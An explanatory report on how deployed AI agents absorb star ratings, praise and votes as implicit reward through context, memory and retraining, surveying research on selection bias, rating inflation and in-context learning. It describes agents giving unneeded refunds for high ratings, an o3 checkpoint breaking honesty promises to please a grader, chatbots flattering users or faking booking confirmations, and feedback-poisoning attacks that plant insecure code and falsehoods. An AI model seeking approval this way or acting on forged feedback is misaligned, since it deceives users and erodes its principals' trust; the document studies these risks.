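# How Deployed AI Agents Come to Treat Reviews, Ratings and Praise as Reward

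## What it means for a social signal to act as a reward

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. For example, it might look up an order, issue a payment, read the result and then choose its next action. Companies use such agents for customer service, coding and shopping, and users respond by leaving star ratings, thanking the agent, complaining, or keeping or undoing its work. Any such reaction, whether from a user, the public or another agent, is a social signal. Social signals can change how an agent behaves later, whether or not a developer designed it to respond to them.

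Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints. After each conversation, the shop's software saves a note of what the customer asked, what the agent did and the customer's star rating. When a new customer writes, the software finds the most similar notes and shows them to the model. Because refunds have tended to earn five stars, the agent soon starts offering them to people who only asked where their parcel was. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent much like this one and reports that the habit also formed in simulated conversations.

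An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in a given situation. For the shop's agent, that rule is partly in the weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), partly in the prompt (its standing instructions) and partly in its memory (notes the software stores outside the model). Retrieval means fetching notes from that memory or pages from the web. A note or page can affect the model's next output only if it is in the context window, the text the model can read when it produces that output.

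Reward, in the technical sense, is a number that follows an action and that a learning procedure uses to make such actions more or less likely. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that brought more reward. The number is nearly always a measurable proxy for what people want, as a star rating is for good service. In preference tuning, developers collect judgements such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down and adjust the model's weights so that it produces more of what people approved. Often they first train another model to predict the judgements and use its predictions as the reward. Online fine-tuning repeats the weight update on data from the model's current use. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper in favour of agents that never stop learning, gives the example of Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool whose cycle of release and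 data collection takes one and a half to two hours.

### How an agent can change while its weights stay fixed

Shao and colleagues put the general loop into one line. An agent has components θ = (M, mem, T, W): the model, its memory, its tools, and its workflow, which is the order in which the software calls the other parts. Given a task, the agent produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. Feedback r then arrives, from outside or from the agent's own assessment of itself, and an update function f produces the next version of the agent:

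θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Over many tasks, each update starts from the result of the last, so θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). The designer wants the f that maximizes the total of some utility u(τᵢ, rᵢ). The software records both inputs to u. If u rises with the star rating, an unneeded refund that gets five stars counts for more than a correct refusal that gets two, unless the designer also includes the cost of the refund in u.

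f does not have to change M. In the shop, f adds a note containing τ and r to the memory and leaves the other three components unchanged. When the next customer writes, the model computes the probability of each possible action from its weights and its context, p(action | context; M). M is the same as before, but the context now includes a note recording a refund followed by a five-star rating, so the probability of another refund can rise.

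The effect of such a change can be large. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, complete three rounds of programming tasks and condense its experience into written strategies. Beforehand, the agent had refused 99.4% of a set of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context and the same weights, it refused 54.4%. No customer rated anything in the experiment, so it is evidence about f but provides little evidence about praise.

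Whether the agent has learned anything here depends mostly on where one draws the boundary of the policy. One could say that the policy is fixed and only its input has changed. This section counts the prompt and the memory as part of the policy, so the shop's policy changed on the day the first note was added. The shop loses the same money under either description. Behdin and colleagues define a policy as a mapping from the agent's state (its compressed history) to probabilities over actions, and a learning rule as a mapping from histories to policies. Whether an agent is still learning then depends on which set of policies and which learning rule one is considering. They allow that context can in principle serve as a learning rule, but leave open whether a finite context window can support the harder parts of learning, such as working out which of many earlier actions earned a result.

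### Chosen targets, implicit rewards and plain facts

Sometimes developers choose a rating as a training target. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's reply. Developers usually rely on expert annotators who judge replies against written guidelines, but Han's team trained a model to predict hearts from ordinary users. They gave its score a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 in the training objective, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They call the hearts a practical proxy and list their reasons for choosing them. OpenAI likewise used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users. Such choices can turn out badly, but because developers make them deliberately, they can reduce the weight they give the rating.

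The refund agent has no such number. The shop collected ratings to monitor quality, and an engineer added memory so that the agent would stop repeating its mistakes. Together, the ratings and the memory made refunds more likely. An implicit reward is a signal that nobody set as the training target but that still makes the behaviour before it more or less likely.

A review may also simply convey a fact. A customer writes that the link in the agent's email is broken, and from then on the agent sends a different link. The customer's disapproval did not cause the change, because a cheerful message with the same fact would have had the same effect.

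Most real reactions mix approval with information, and engineers who train on them have had to separate the two. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the approval "evaluative" and the information "directive". Its system updates a personal agent's weights from its user's replies. A separate model reads each reply, votes +1, −1 or 0 on the preceding action, and decides whether the reply contains a correction worth extracting. "Thanks, looks good" gives only a score, while "You should have checked the file first" gives a poor score and a hint about what to do instead. The system trains on both because scores are plentiful and hints are scarcer.

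*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes finer categories for shoppers' replies, including explicit criticism, comparisons that reveal a preference, and changing the subject or giving up. The last turn of a conversation has no reply, so the training data uses a line about whether the shopper eventually bought something. A purchase indicates approval of a sort, but not the reason for it.

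A verdict without further detail may be enough to steer a process. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a check outside the agent accepted or rejected each round of its work. Across three runs per condition, the final output averaged 113.0 on the study's scale when the feedback also included the measured results and 110.0 when it contained only the accept-or-reject verdict, and the ranges overlapped. The check also preserved the best state reached so far whatever the agent did next, so some of that performance may not have depended on how the agent responded to the verdict. Testing whether approval itself influences an agent requires a more direct comparison.

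### A test for implicit reward

An experimenter can test whether approval acts as a reward by changing only the approval, keeping the task and its real outcome fixed, and seeing whether later behaviour changes. For the shop, the experimenter writes three versions of one note. In all of them, a customer asked where a parcel was, the agent gave a refund that the shop's rules did not allow, and the parcel arrived the next morning. One version ends with five stars, another with one star, and the third with a neutral line giving the time the conversation ended. The experimenter then runs the agent many times with each version, with a new customer asking about a parcel, and counts the refunds.

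The neutral version is there because language models tend to copy text that is already in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this problem in six small models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Each model saw a record of a tool call followed by a failure message, a success message, or an acknowledgement that left the result open. Even after the failure message, every model was more likely to write the same call again than it had been before the attempt. About 83% of that increase came from the mere presence of the call in the context. The copying effect was weaker in the larger models, but it could still confound an experiment that compares a five-star note with no note, because refunds might go up simply because the note contains the word "refund".

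Gumaan's way round this, which is to subtract the neutral case, carries over to praise:

effect of approval = log π(a | C, a, outcome, praise) − log π(a | C, a, outcome, no verdict)

Here π(a | …) is the probability that the agent takes action a again, and C is the rest of the context. A value above zero means that the praise made the action more likely, beyond any effect of the agent having seen the action before. Replacing the praise with a complaint measures the effect of disapproval.

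Holding the outcome fixed is hard because approval is normally evidence about the outcome. If the note leaves out what happened to the parcel, an agent that sees five stars may sensibly infer that something went right and repeat the action. So the note has to state the outcome. Even then, the stars are evidence of what customers like, and if the shop's only instruction is to please customers, the agent is supposed to learn their tastes. The experimenter therefore needs a standard other than the ratings, such as the refund rules, for judging whether two outcomes are the same. Even if notes in the context have no effect, the same ratings might have a considerable effect when used in training.

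This reasoning is close to a definition of agency from 2022. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues) counts a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rating test varies only how the system's actions affect other people's reactions.

### Whether the agent wants the praise

A finding that an agent treats ratings as reward describes how ratings affect its behaviour. It does not imply that the agent wants them or has any notion of being rated.

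*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the standard argument about training on reward, which is that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If those computations dealt with parcels and order numbers, training strengthens dispositions about them. It is likely to strengthen a pursuit of reward for its own sake only where something like that pursuit was already present. Turner limits the argument to one common class of training methods, and it doesn't transfer neatly to memory, where the model reads the words "five stars" beside the refund. The model could reason about how the rating and the refund are connected, or it could just continue the pattern, as it would with any list of examples.

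Observing the agent's ordinary behaviour will not show which motivation it has. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that training selects for behaviour, and that quite different motivations can produce behaviour that scores equally well. The shop's agent might refund late parcels out of crude habit, or it might favour whatever satisfies the customer or whatever earns high ratings. All of these earn the same rating, but they should lead to different behaviour if the shop tells the agent that a conversation will go unrated, since only an agent that favours high ratings has a reason to stop offering refunds.

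Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, built a similar test for graders, the automated processes that score a model's outputs. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader's preferences, then gave both copies a task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and finishing the work. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. The 87% was close to the checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so most of the gap arose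 because the honesty documents reduced promise-breaking. An earlier checkpoint showed a much smaller gap, 40% against 24%.

So some models do track what scores them, and in this run the tendency grew with training. This doesn't establish whether a released agent does the same with customers' star ratings, and neither does a habit of giving refunds on its own.

### Three routes from reaction to behaviour

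Social signals influence an agent's behaviour through text in the context window, stored memory and changed weights. These routes differ in how long the effect lasts and how many people it reaches.

Feedback in the context window takes effect immediately, because the model reads a user's "perfect, thanks" before producing its next reply. An agent that searches the web may also find reviews of its work that weren't addressed to it. The effect ends when the software clears the window, unless the text remains where a later search can find it.

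Stored memory lets a reaction affect the agent after the conversation ends. The software saves the rating, or a lesson the model drew from it, and puts it back into the context weeks later. If all customers share one memory store, one five-star rating can change how the agent treats the next thousand customers. Tools and workflows that an agent saves and reuses can carry the effect of past feedback in much the same way, so this section groups them with memory.

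When developers train a model on deployment traces, the records of what agents did and how people responded, the changed weights affect everyone who uses the model. What the model learned is not stored as a separate entry that someone could find and delete. The same thank-you can take all three routes in turn, first appearing in the agent's context, then being saved as a note in its memory, and later becoming a training example. An operator who notices the refund habit at the memory stage can delete some notes. After training, fixing it requires going back to an older version of the model or training it again.

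## What ratings, reviews and praise measure, and how they can be forged

However a rating reaches an agent, it still has the errors it had when the customer left it. A five-star rating depends on much more than how well the agent did. *Online Reviews*, by Bondi and Rossi, breaks a rating down into the quality the customer experienced, what the customer expected, the context, strategic distortion, personal taste, and the decision to leave a review at all. Much of the research on these factors comes from marketplaces where people rate other people, and some of it applies to software better than the rest.

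### Who rates and who stays silent

Users rarely rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google, where every reply comes with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The 372 developers in the sample used the buttons on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

People with strong opinions are the most likely to post reviews, which biases the sample in a way that small size alone would not. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) gathered more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that on most of them the reviews cluster at the extremes of the rating scale. They confirmed through experiments and surveys that this self-selection was an important cause, and showed that it makes reviews less informative.

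The size of the resulting error depends on how much likelier one group is to vote than the other. Let q be the share of conversations that satisfied the user, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user votes, and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. If everyone votes honestly, then

share of thumbs-up among the votes = q·r₊ / (q·r₊ + (1 − q)·r₋)

When satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to vote (r₊ = r₋), the votes give the true q. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to user feedback, against a corrected estimate of 83%. For the formula to turn 83% into 34%, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine and a half times as likely to vote as satisfied ones.

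The 83% is also an estimate, and it can't be calculated from the votes alone because many combinations of q, r₊ and r₋ give the same counts. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, tested this on a public dataset where they knew the true quality and could simulate the missing votes. Statistical corrections that assumed almost nothing about response rates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. Adding rough figures for how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outnumber them reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

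On eBay the bias ran the other way, toward positive feedback. Dellarocas and Wood, in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, modelled the experiences of traders who left no feedback. *Estimating trading risks through online feedback* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2008) summarizes their results for 51,062 rare-coin auctions in 2002. About 99% of the feedback on eBay was positive, but the model estimated that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied and that another 20.4% were neutral or mildly dissatisfied. Many in this second group seem to have left no feedback. At the time, traders could see each other's comments immediately, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return.

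eBay users remained reluctant to leave negative feedback. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that of 44 million American transactions in October 2011, 0.39% received negative feedback, while 1% led to a formal dispute. More than half of the disputed transactions must therefore have received no negative feedback.

People complain to chatbots more often than they praise them, possibly because they don't have to fear retaliation. When Nam and colleagues ran an automatic sentiment check on what the Google developers typed, about 7% of turns were negative and 1% were positive.

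Missing ratings can mislead an agent that learns from its ratings as much as wrong ones can. Suppose the shop's customers often leave five stars after a needless refund and one star after a correct refusal, but leave no rating when the agent simply tells them where their parcel is. A memory that keeps only rated conversations will then contain many refunds and refusals but hardly any plain answers. Even if every rating is honest, the agent will have little evidence that a plain answer is an option.

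### Herding

People who can see earlier votes are influenced by them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured this effect on a social news site by giving randomly chosen comments an artificial upvote or downvote. Random selection made the comments in each group equally good on average, so any later difference came from the added vote. An artificial upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. Other users tended to correct artificial downvotes.

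The upvote worked partly by drawing more people into voting and partly by changing their opinions. Taylor (2013) briefly summarizes the study in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* and calls the result path dependence, meaning that the final score depends partly on how the voting happened to start. Ten upvotes on a public page are therefore weaker evidence than ten upvotes from people who each judged the work alone.

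Herding happens when raters can see earlier ratings, so it should hardly affect a thumbs-up button whose count only the company sees. It matters more for public reviews, where the crowd may not cancel out its own errors. On this site, users corrected unfair criticism much better than unearned praise.

### How the same work earns more stars over time

On a freelance marketplace, the average rating that employers gave rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines how much of this came from better work. The researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comment, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but not nearly enough to account for the higher ratings, and the researchers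 attribute more than half of the increase to falling standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The platform had also begun asking employers for a private rating that the worker would never see. Of the employers who said in private that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Employers almost never gave a good rating in private and a bad one in public.

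Filippas and colleagues attribute the inflation to the consequences of a bad rating. Employers may fear an angry worker, or may not want to damage the worker's prospects. Once most workers have five stars, a three-star rating does more damage than it used to, so employers become more reluctant to give one, and the average rises again.

After ten months, the platform started publishing the private scores, but only as averages over batches of employers, so a worker could rarely tell who had given which score. Private scores began to rise immediately, while the written comments changed little. Workers could hardly retaliate, so employers more likely raised their scores because they didn't want to hurt the worker.

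It is uncertain how much ratings of AI agents will inflate. Filippas and colleagues' theory predicts less inflation where the relationship is less personal, and they point out that Amazon product ratings are more spread out. An agent is closer to a product than to a freelancer, unless the customer thinks a human employee will get the blame. But if ratings do inflate, old and new stars will count the same in a memory that keeps ratings for years.

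Biased ratings can still be useful to someone who knows how the bias works. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly with over 95% likelihood. An agent that reads three retrieved notes has neither the many ratings of one seller nor the model of how people rate that this calculation uses.

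### Honest users who reward the wrong thing

Feedback can also be wrong even when the sample is fair. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a study of chatbots trained on simulated approval, lists four reasons: people like validation, they judge too soon, they don't see everything the agent did, and some of them mean harm. The paper calls a user "gameable" if an agent can get good feedback from them by harmful means.

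In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could lead the user to hold false beliefs, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements, or act against their own values. In some of these conversations, Claude validated elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it called a user's partner "toxic". Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

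These users chose to give ratings, as raters do elsewhere, so the average user might react differently. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may want to defer to the chatbot. Even so, a developer who trained on these ratings would be training on the reactions of the users who chose to give them.

In the same study, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, writing that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. A rating given when the draft appears can't reflect that regret. Collecting the rating later only partly solves the problem, because most users who had acted on false beliefs the chatbot had endorsed went on believing them.

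Williams and colleagues use a booking assistant to show how ratings can go wrong when users see only part of what an assistant does. A user asks for a flight, and the booking tool the assistant calls returns an error. The user sees only the assistant's message, so they may give a thumbs-up to a false confirmation and a thumbs-down to an honest report of the error. Some users like validation more than others, but none of them can see the tool's error. Nam and colleagues make a similar point about programmers, who may be pleased with code that looks right but is subtly wrong.

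The shop's customers are in the same position, since they can't see the refund rules. Their five-star ratings may accurately reflect how they feel about getting money back.

### Feedback in ordinary conversation

Users rarely click the rating buttons, so developers have turned to what users say later in the conversation, which often includes a correction as well as a verdict. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the opening request in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback. Nearly all of it was negative, with users rephrasing their request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something the reply had left out.

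Praise was rare, and some of it went to replies that didn't deserve it. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random requests. In LMSYS, where people compare models, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety rules), and users were thanking the model for going along.

Liu and colleagues then trained small models on the feedback. One method made praised replies more likely and criticized ones less likely. Using this method with feedback from LMSYS left Vicuna-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, at 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. Its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Another small model, Mistral-7B, improved on both tests when trained on feedback from WildChat.

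They also tried to use the content of the complaints. A stronger model rewrote the criticized replies, either with the user's complaint in view or from scratch, and the small models were trained on the rewrites. With the WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored higher on MT-Bench when the stronger model had seen the complaint (6.86 versus 6.38) but lower on WildBench (23.4 versus 28.0). One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They conclude that such feedback is a noisy learning signal.

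Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute this and attribute the earlier result to the scoring. They had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's complaint, then checked whether each revision fixed the problem the user had raised. On real conversations, including the complaint raised a large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and a small model's from 26% to 53%. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, another language model rated that revision as the better one only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Both benchmarks in the earlier study also used a language model as the judge, so the criticism could apply to them.

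The figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look. When people checked the automatic verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed, their agreement with those verdicts, corrected for chance, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 on artificial errors, where the right answer was known. The complaint still helped there, raising the large model's score from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. So corrections do seem valuable, though the size of the benefit in real chats is uncertain.

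Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to be selective about feedback to get these results. An automatic filter judged that only 47.9% of it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but a developer who trained on it would teach the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers also excluded praise because they were studying how to improve bad replies. They defend only the information in complaints, so the doubts that Liu and colleagues raise about training on praise remain.

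### When the voters are agents

Moltbook, a forum where every account belongs to an AI agent, has upvotes, downvotes and "karma" (an account's reputation score), but the agents barely use them. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days in early 2026. They found no upvotes on 53.9% of the posts and no downvotes on 99.1%. The comments received 1,084 downvotes in total, and 97.3% of them had no upvotes. On Reddit, the human forum that Moltbook imitates, downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of all votes.

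The likely reason is how the agents are instructed. An agent joins Moltbook by installing a set of instruction files, and every half hour its software fetches a checklist from the site and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the checklist included commenting, while the advice to upvote good posts appeared elsewhere and had little effect. A post without votes on a human forum has probably failed to interest anyone, but on Moltbook it may only mean that voting was not on the agents' checklist.

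The votes that agents did cast had little to do with what the posts contained. A post's upvotes had a correlation of 0.063 with its length and 0.018 with whether it included a link, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Upvotes correlated more strongly with the number of comments, at 0.317, probably because posts with early upvotes appear higher in the feed and so attract more of both. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points and four posts.

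Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the votes don't indicate quality. That is slightly stronger than their evidence supports, because length and links are crude measures of quality and agents could have been voting for something else. Even so, an operator would have almost no justification for using Moltbook karma to measure how good an agent is. Whether agents change what they post in response to votes is a separate question.

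### Forged feedback

Feedback poisoning means giving dishonest ratings to change how a system behaves. An early demonstration targeted tools that write code, many of which learn from whether a programmer accepts, dismisses or edits a suggestion. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that developers or researchers had drawn on user reactions to improve seven kinds of component in such tools, including the model itself, the filter on incoming requests and the software that ranks suggestions.

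Sun and colleagues then attacked two systems they had built from published designs. One stored users' corrected suggestions and later retrieved them as examples for GPT-3.5. The researchers submitted false corrections and got the model to suggest dangerous commands and malicious links. The other system regularly retrained its model on feedback, and a small number of false samples taught it to suggest insecure code and advertisements. The existing defences they examined did not solve the problem. In both attacks the user could write the harmful text, because an edited suggestion counted as feedback.

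*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage. Its attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the model's replies but can't see or edit the training data. A vote can only reinforce something the model has already produced, so the attacker seems to have little room to do harm.

The attack gets around this by using a request that the model answers falsely about half the time. The attacker upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones. An even split is useful because training has little to change if the model always gives the false answer, and the attacker has nothing to upvote if it never does. When the provider next trains on its users' votes, the preference for the false answer can spread to ordinary questions on the subject.

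Hillel and colleagues first tested how much a model could absorb in the best case, using privileged access to put false answers directly into the training data. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public set of ordinary feedback. After training, Zephyr-7B chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a provider who checked only general ability would have seen nothing wrong.

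When the attacker used only prompts and votes, the same 200 poisoned examples raised the rate at which the model chose false claims about an invented animal from 5% to 51%. The rate reached 65% when the attacker added the target question to the prompts. The score for general ability again stayed about the same. Each question had two possible answers, so 51% is about what guessing would give. The weaker attack stopped the model from favoring true claims but did not clearly make it favor false ones.

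False financial news was easier to plant. Zephyr-7B already chose the false headlines 34% of the time, and the attack raised this to 80.7%. In these tests, success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push in the same direction, and honest votes on other subjects don't counteract them.

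The researchers assembled the feedback themselves and trained two open models with seven billion parameters. They did not use any provider's real system, and they could not test the safeguards that a commercial company may apply before it trains on votes. With another common training method, the effect on the questions about the invented animal was much smaller, at around 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers.

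Open-ended questions were generally harder for the attacker. The model went back to its old answers when asked open-ended questions about the invented animal, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false claim 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned examples.

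Hillel and colleagues think the difference arises because the model already knew how to write code without the check, and that votes can more easily shift a model towards something it already does than teach it a new fact. If that is right, an agent's everyday habits are easier to change with forged votes than its knowledge is. The shop's agent already knows how to give a refund, and customers who want more refunds have a reason to upvote every refund it gives.

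## Learning from feedback inside the context window

A language model can learn a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. When the examples are the model's own earlier attempts, each with a score, they call it in-context reinforcement learning, but they disagree about whether the term is accurate. This matters for reviews, ratings and praise because an agent may copy what it did before whether or not anyone praised it.

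### Ten posts and their likes

Suppose a garden centre uses an agent to write one post a day for a public forum. Each morning the software copies the agent's last ten posts into the prompt, with the number of likes under each, and asks for a new one. Seven of the ten give plain advice and have between two and nine likes. The other three open by telling readers that they are killing their plants, and have 48, 55 and 61 likes. The agent opens its eleventh post with a similar warning, that most people kill their tomatoes by overwatering them.

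Nothing in the software maximizes likes. The counts reach the model as text, just like the words of the posts. The model writes the new post one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes

P(next token | instruction, post₁, likes₁, …, post₁₀, likes₁₀, new post so far; M)

where M, the weights, is the same every morning. Inside the model, a mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation. If the alarming posts contribute more, an alarming first word becomes more probable, and the rest of the post tends to follow from it. The next morning the eleventh post joins the list with its own likes, and the oldest post drops out. After a few weeks the list may contain little except warnings.

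The model may have done no more than infer the task. Ten posts show the subject, length and tone that the garden centre seems to want, and the like counts add almost nothing. Or it may be continuing the pattern of a successful author, since the likeliest next item on a page of popular posts is another post of the kind that became popular. Or it may be searching for a higher score, which means comparing the posts with their likes, working out what raises the number and trying something that could raise it further. These explanations predict different results if someone tampers with the prompt:

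| Change | Inferring the task | Continuing a successful author | Searching for higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the counts of the popular and unpopular posts | Almost no change | More plain advice, which now looks popular | More plain advice, and avoidance of warnings |
| Give all ten posts almost no likes | Another post like the ten | A post typical of an author nobody reads | Something unlike any of the ten |
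| Repeat for many days | No trend in likes | Likes level off near the best example | Likes keep rising through new tactics |

The closest published parallel is a simulated social network that Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, built out of language-model agents. The agents vote on each other's posts, and one of the rewards that the software reports back to them includes the term

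F = ½ (1 + tanh((likes − dislikes) / (posts × other agents)))

If an agent publishes one post, F is about 0.88 if every other agent likes it, 0.5 if nobody votes, and 0.12 if everybody dislikes it. Agents that also received tips from a "coach" formed stable ties resembling those in real online communities. But these agents were already planning to raise their reward, and they earned part of it just by posting, so we can't tell from this result whether likes alone would have changed what they wrote.

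### Experiments with scores in the prompt

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories without showing them the correct answers. After each guess, the software told the model whether it was right and could add the question, the guess and the verdict to its context. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When the researchers removed the verdicts, or reversed them so that wrong guesses counted as right, the models barely improved. The models evidently could not infer the task from the questions and their own guesses alone.

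But the successful versions of the method discarded every wrong guess before the model could read it. When the software left the failures in, the simplest version did not learn effectively. The software therefore did much of the selection, and the model could improve by imitating the good examples that remained. Monea and colleagues attribute the gains to ordinary in-context learning combined with exploration and filtering. They also tried showing the model a fresh random sample of past guesses each time. The model still learned something when the sample included failures marked as failures, which suggests that the verdicts themselves had some effect.

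*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) argues that models do maximize the score. One of its tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 tried each of 100 puzzles 50 times, with its previous attempts and their numerical scores in the prompt. GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, by rating after each step how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. It solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and the researchers used the true answer to pick the best.

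Performance dropped when Song and colleagues set every score to zero or kept only the last three attempts. Asking for a different answer each time without giving scores did much worse than the full method, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Their best evidence for search comes from a task where the model had to reproduce abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Independent attempts soon stopped improving, but with scores in the prompt, the overlap with the real abstracts kept growing over 200 rounds. The model could not have memorized those abstracts, so the scores must have supplied information about them.

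While Qwen3-32B was doing a writing task, attention to an earlier answer correlated with that answer's score in 29.1% of the attention heads examined (the separate units that carry out attention), compared with about 5% expected by chance. This shows that the score affects processing inside the model, but not how much those heads change the output.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on agents, also describes the model as maximizing a numerical reward. But the garden centre's prompt is less explicit than those in Song's experiments, which labelled each number as a reward and told the model to improve on its best attempts, try something new, or choose between the two. The version without any of these instructions was not among the best performers.

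### When the scores are false or missing

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the reward-maximizing account more stringently. They had Qwen-3.5-9B repeatedly attempt the same programming problems and tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The prompt included up to ten earlier attempts, and the model received true scores, reversed scores, random scores or none. It improved by nearly the same amount in all four conditions. The model did slightly worse with reversed scores than with true ones on the programming problems, but much better than it did with no earlier attempts in the prompt.

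They then gave six models fixed sets of attempts, so that only the scores differed. Attempts with true scores led to better results than no attempts in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem. True scores beat both reversed and random scores in only 14 of those 147. Ties counted as insensitivity to reward, so problems that a model solved equally well in every condition could lead to an underestimate of the scores' effect.

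A more direct measurement compares how likely the model is to write an earlier attempt τ again when τ is in the prompt and when it is not:

Δ = log π(τ | task, all attempts) − log π(τ | task, all attempts except τ)

With no scores in the prompt, Δ for the worst attempt was 0.416 per token, which means that showing the attempt made its average token about 1.5 times as likely. Adding a score shifted Δ in the direction reinforcement learning predicts, with high scores making repetition more likely and low scores making it less likely. The largest shift was 0.058, a factor of about 1.06 and only 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. Copying also had the larger effect in Gumaan's experiments with failed tool calls.

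The order of the attempts influenced the model's output more than their scores did. When Kwon and colleagues moved the best attempt to the end of the list, the model reproduced it in 13.2% of its outputs, up from 3.0%. Moving the worst attempt there made little difference. Marking every attempt as a failure reduced the share of outputs that copied any of them only slightly, from 30.5% to about 27%. Telling the model to try a different direction left the share at about 30%. Copying fell to about 12% when the software replaced the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong.

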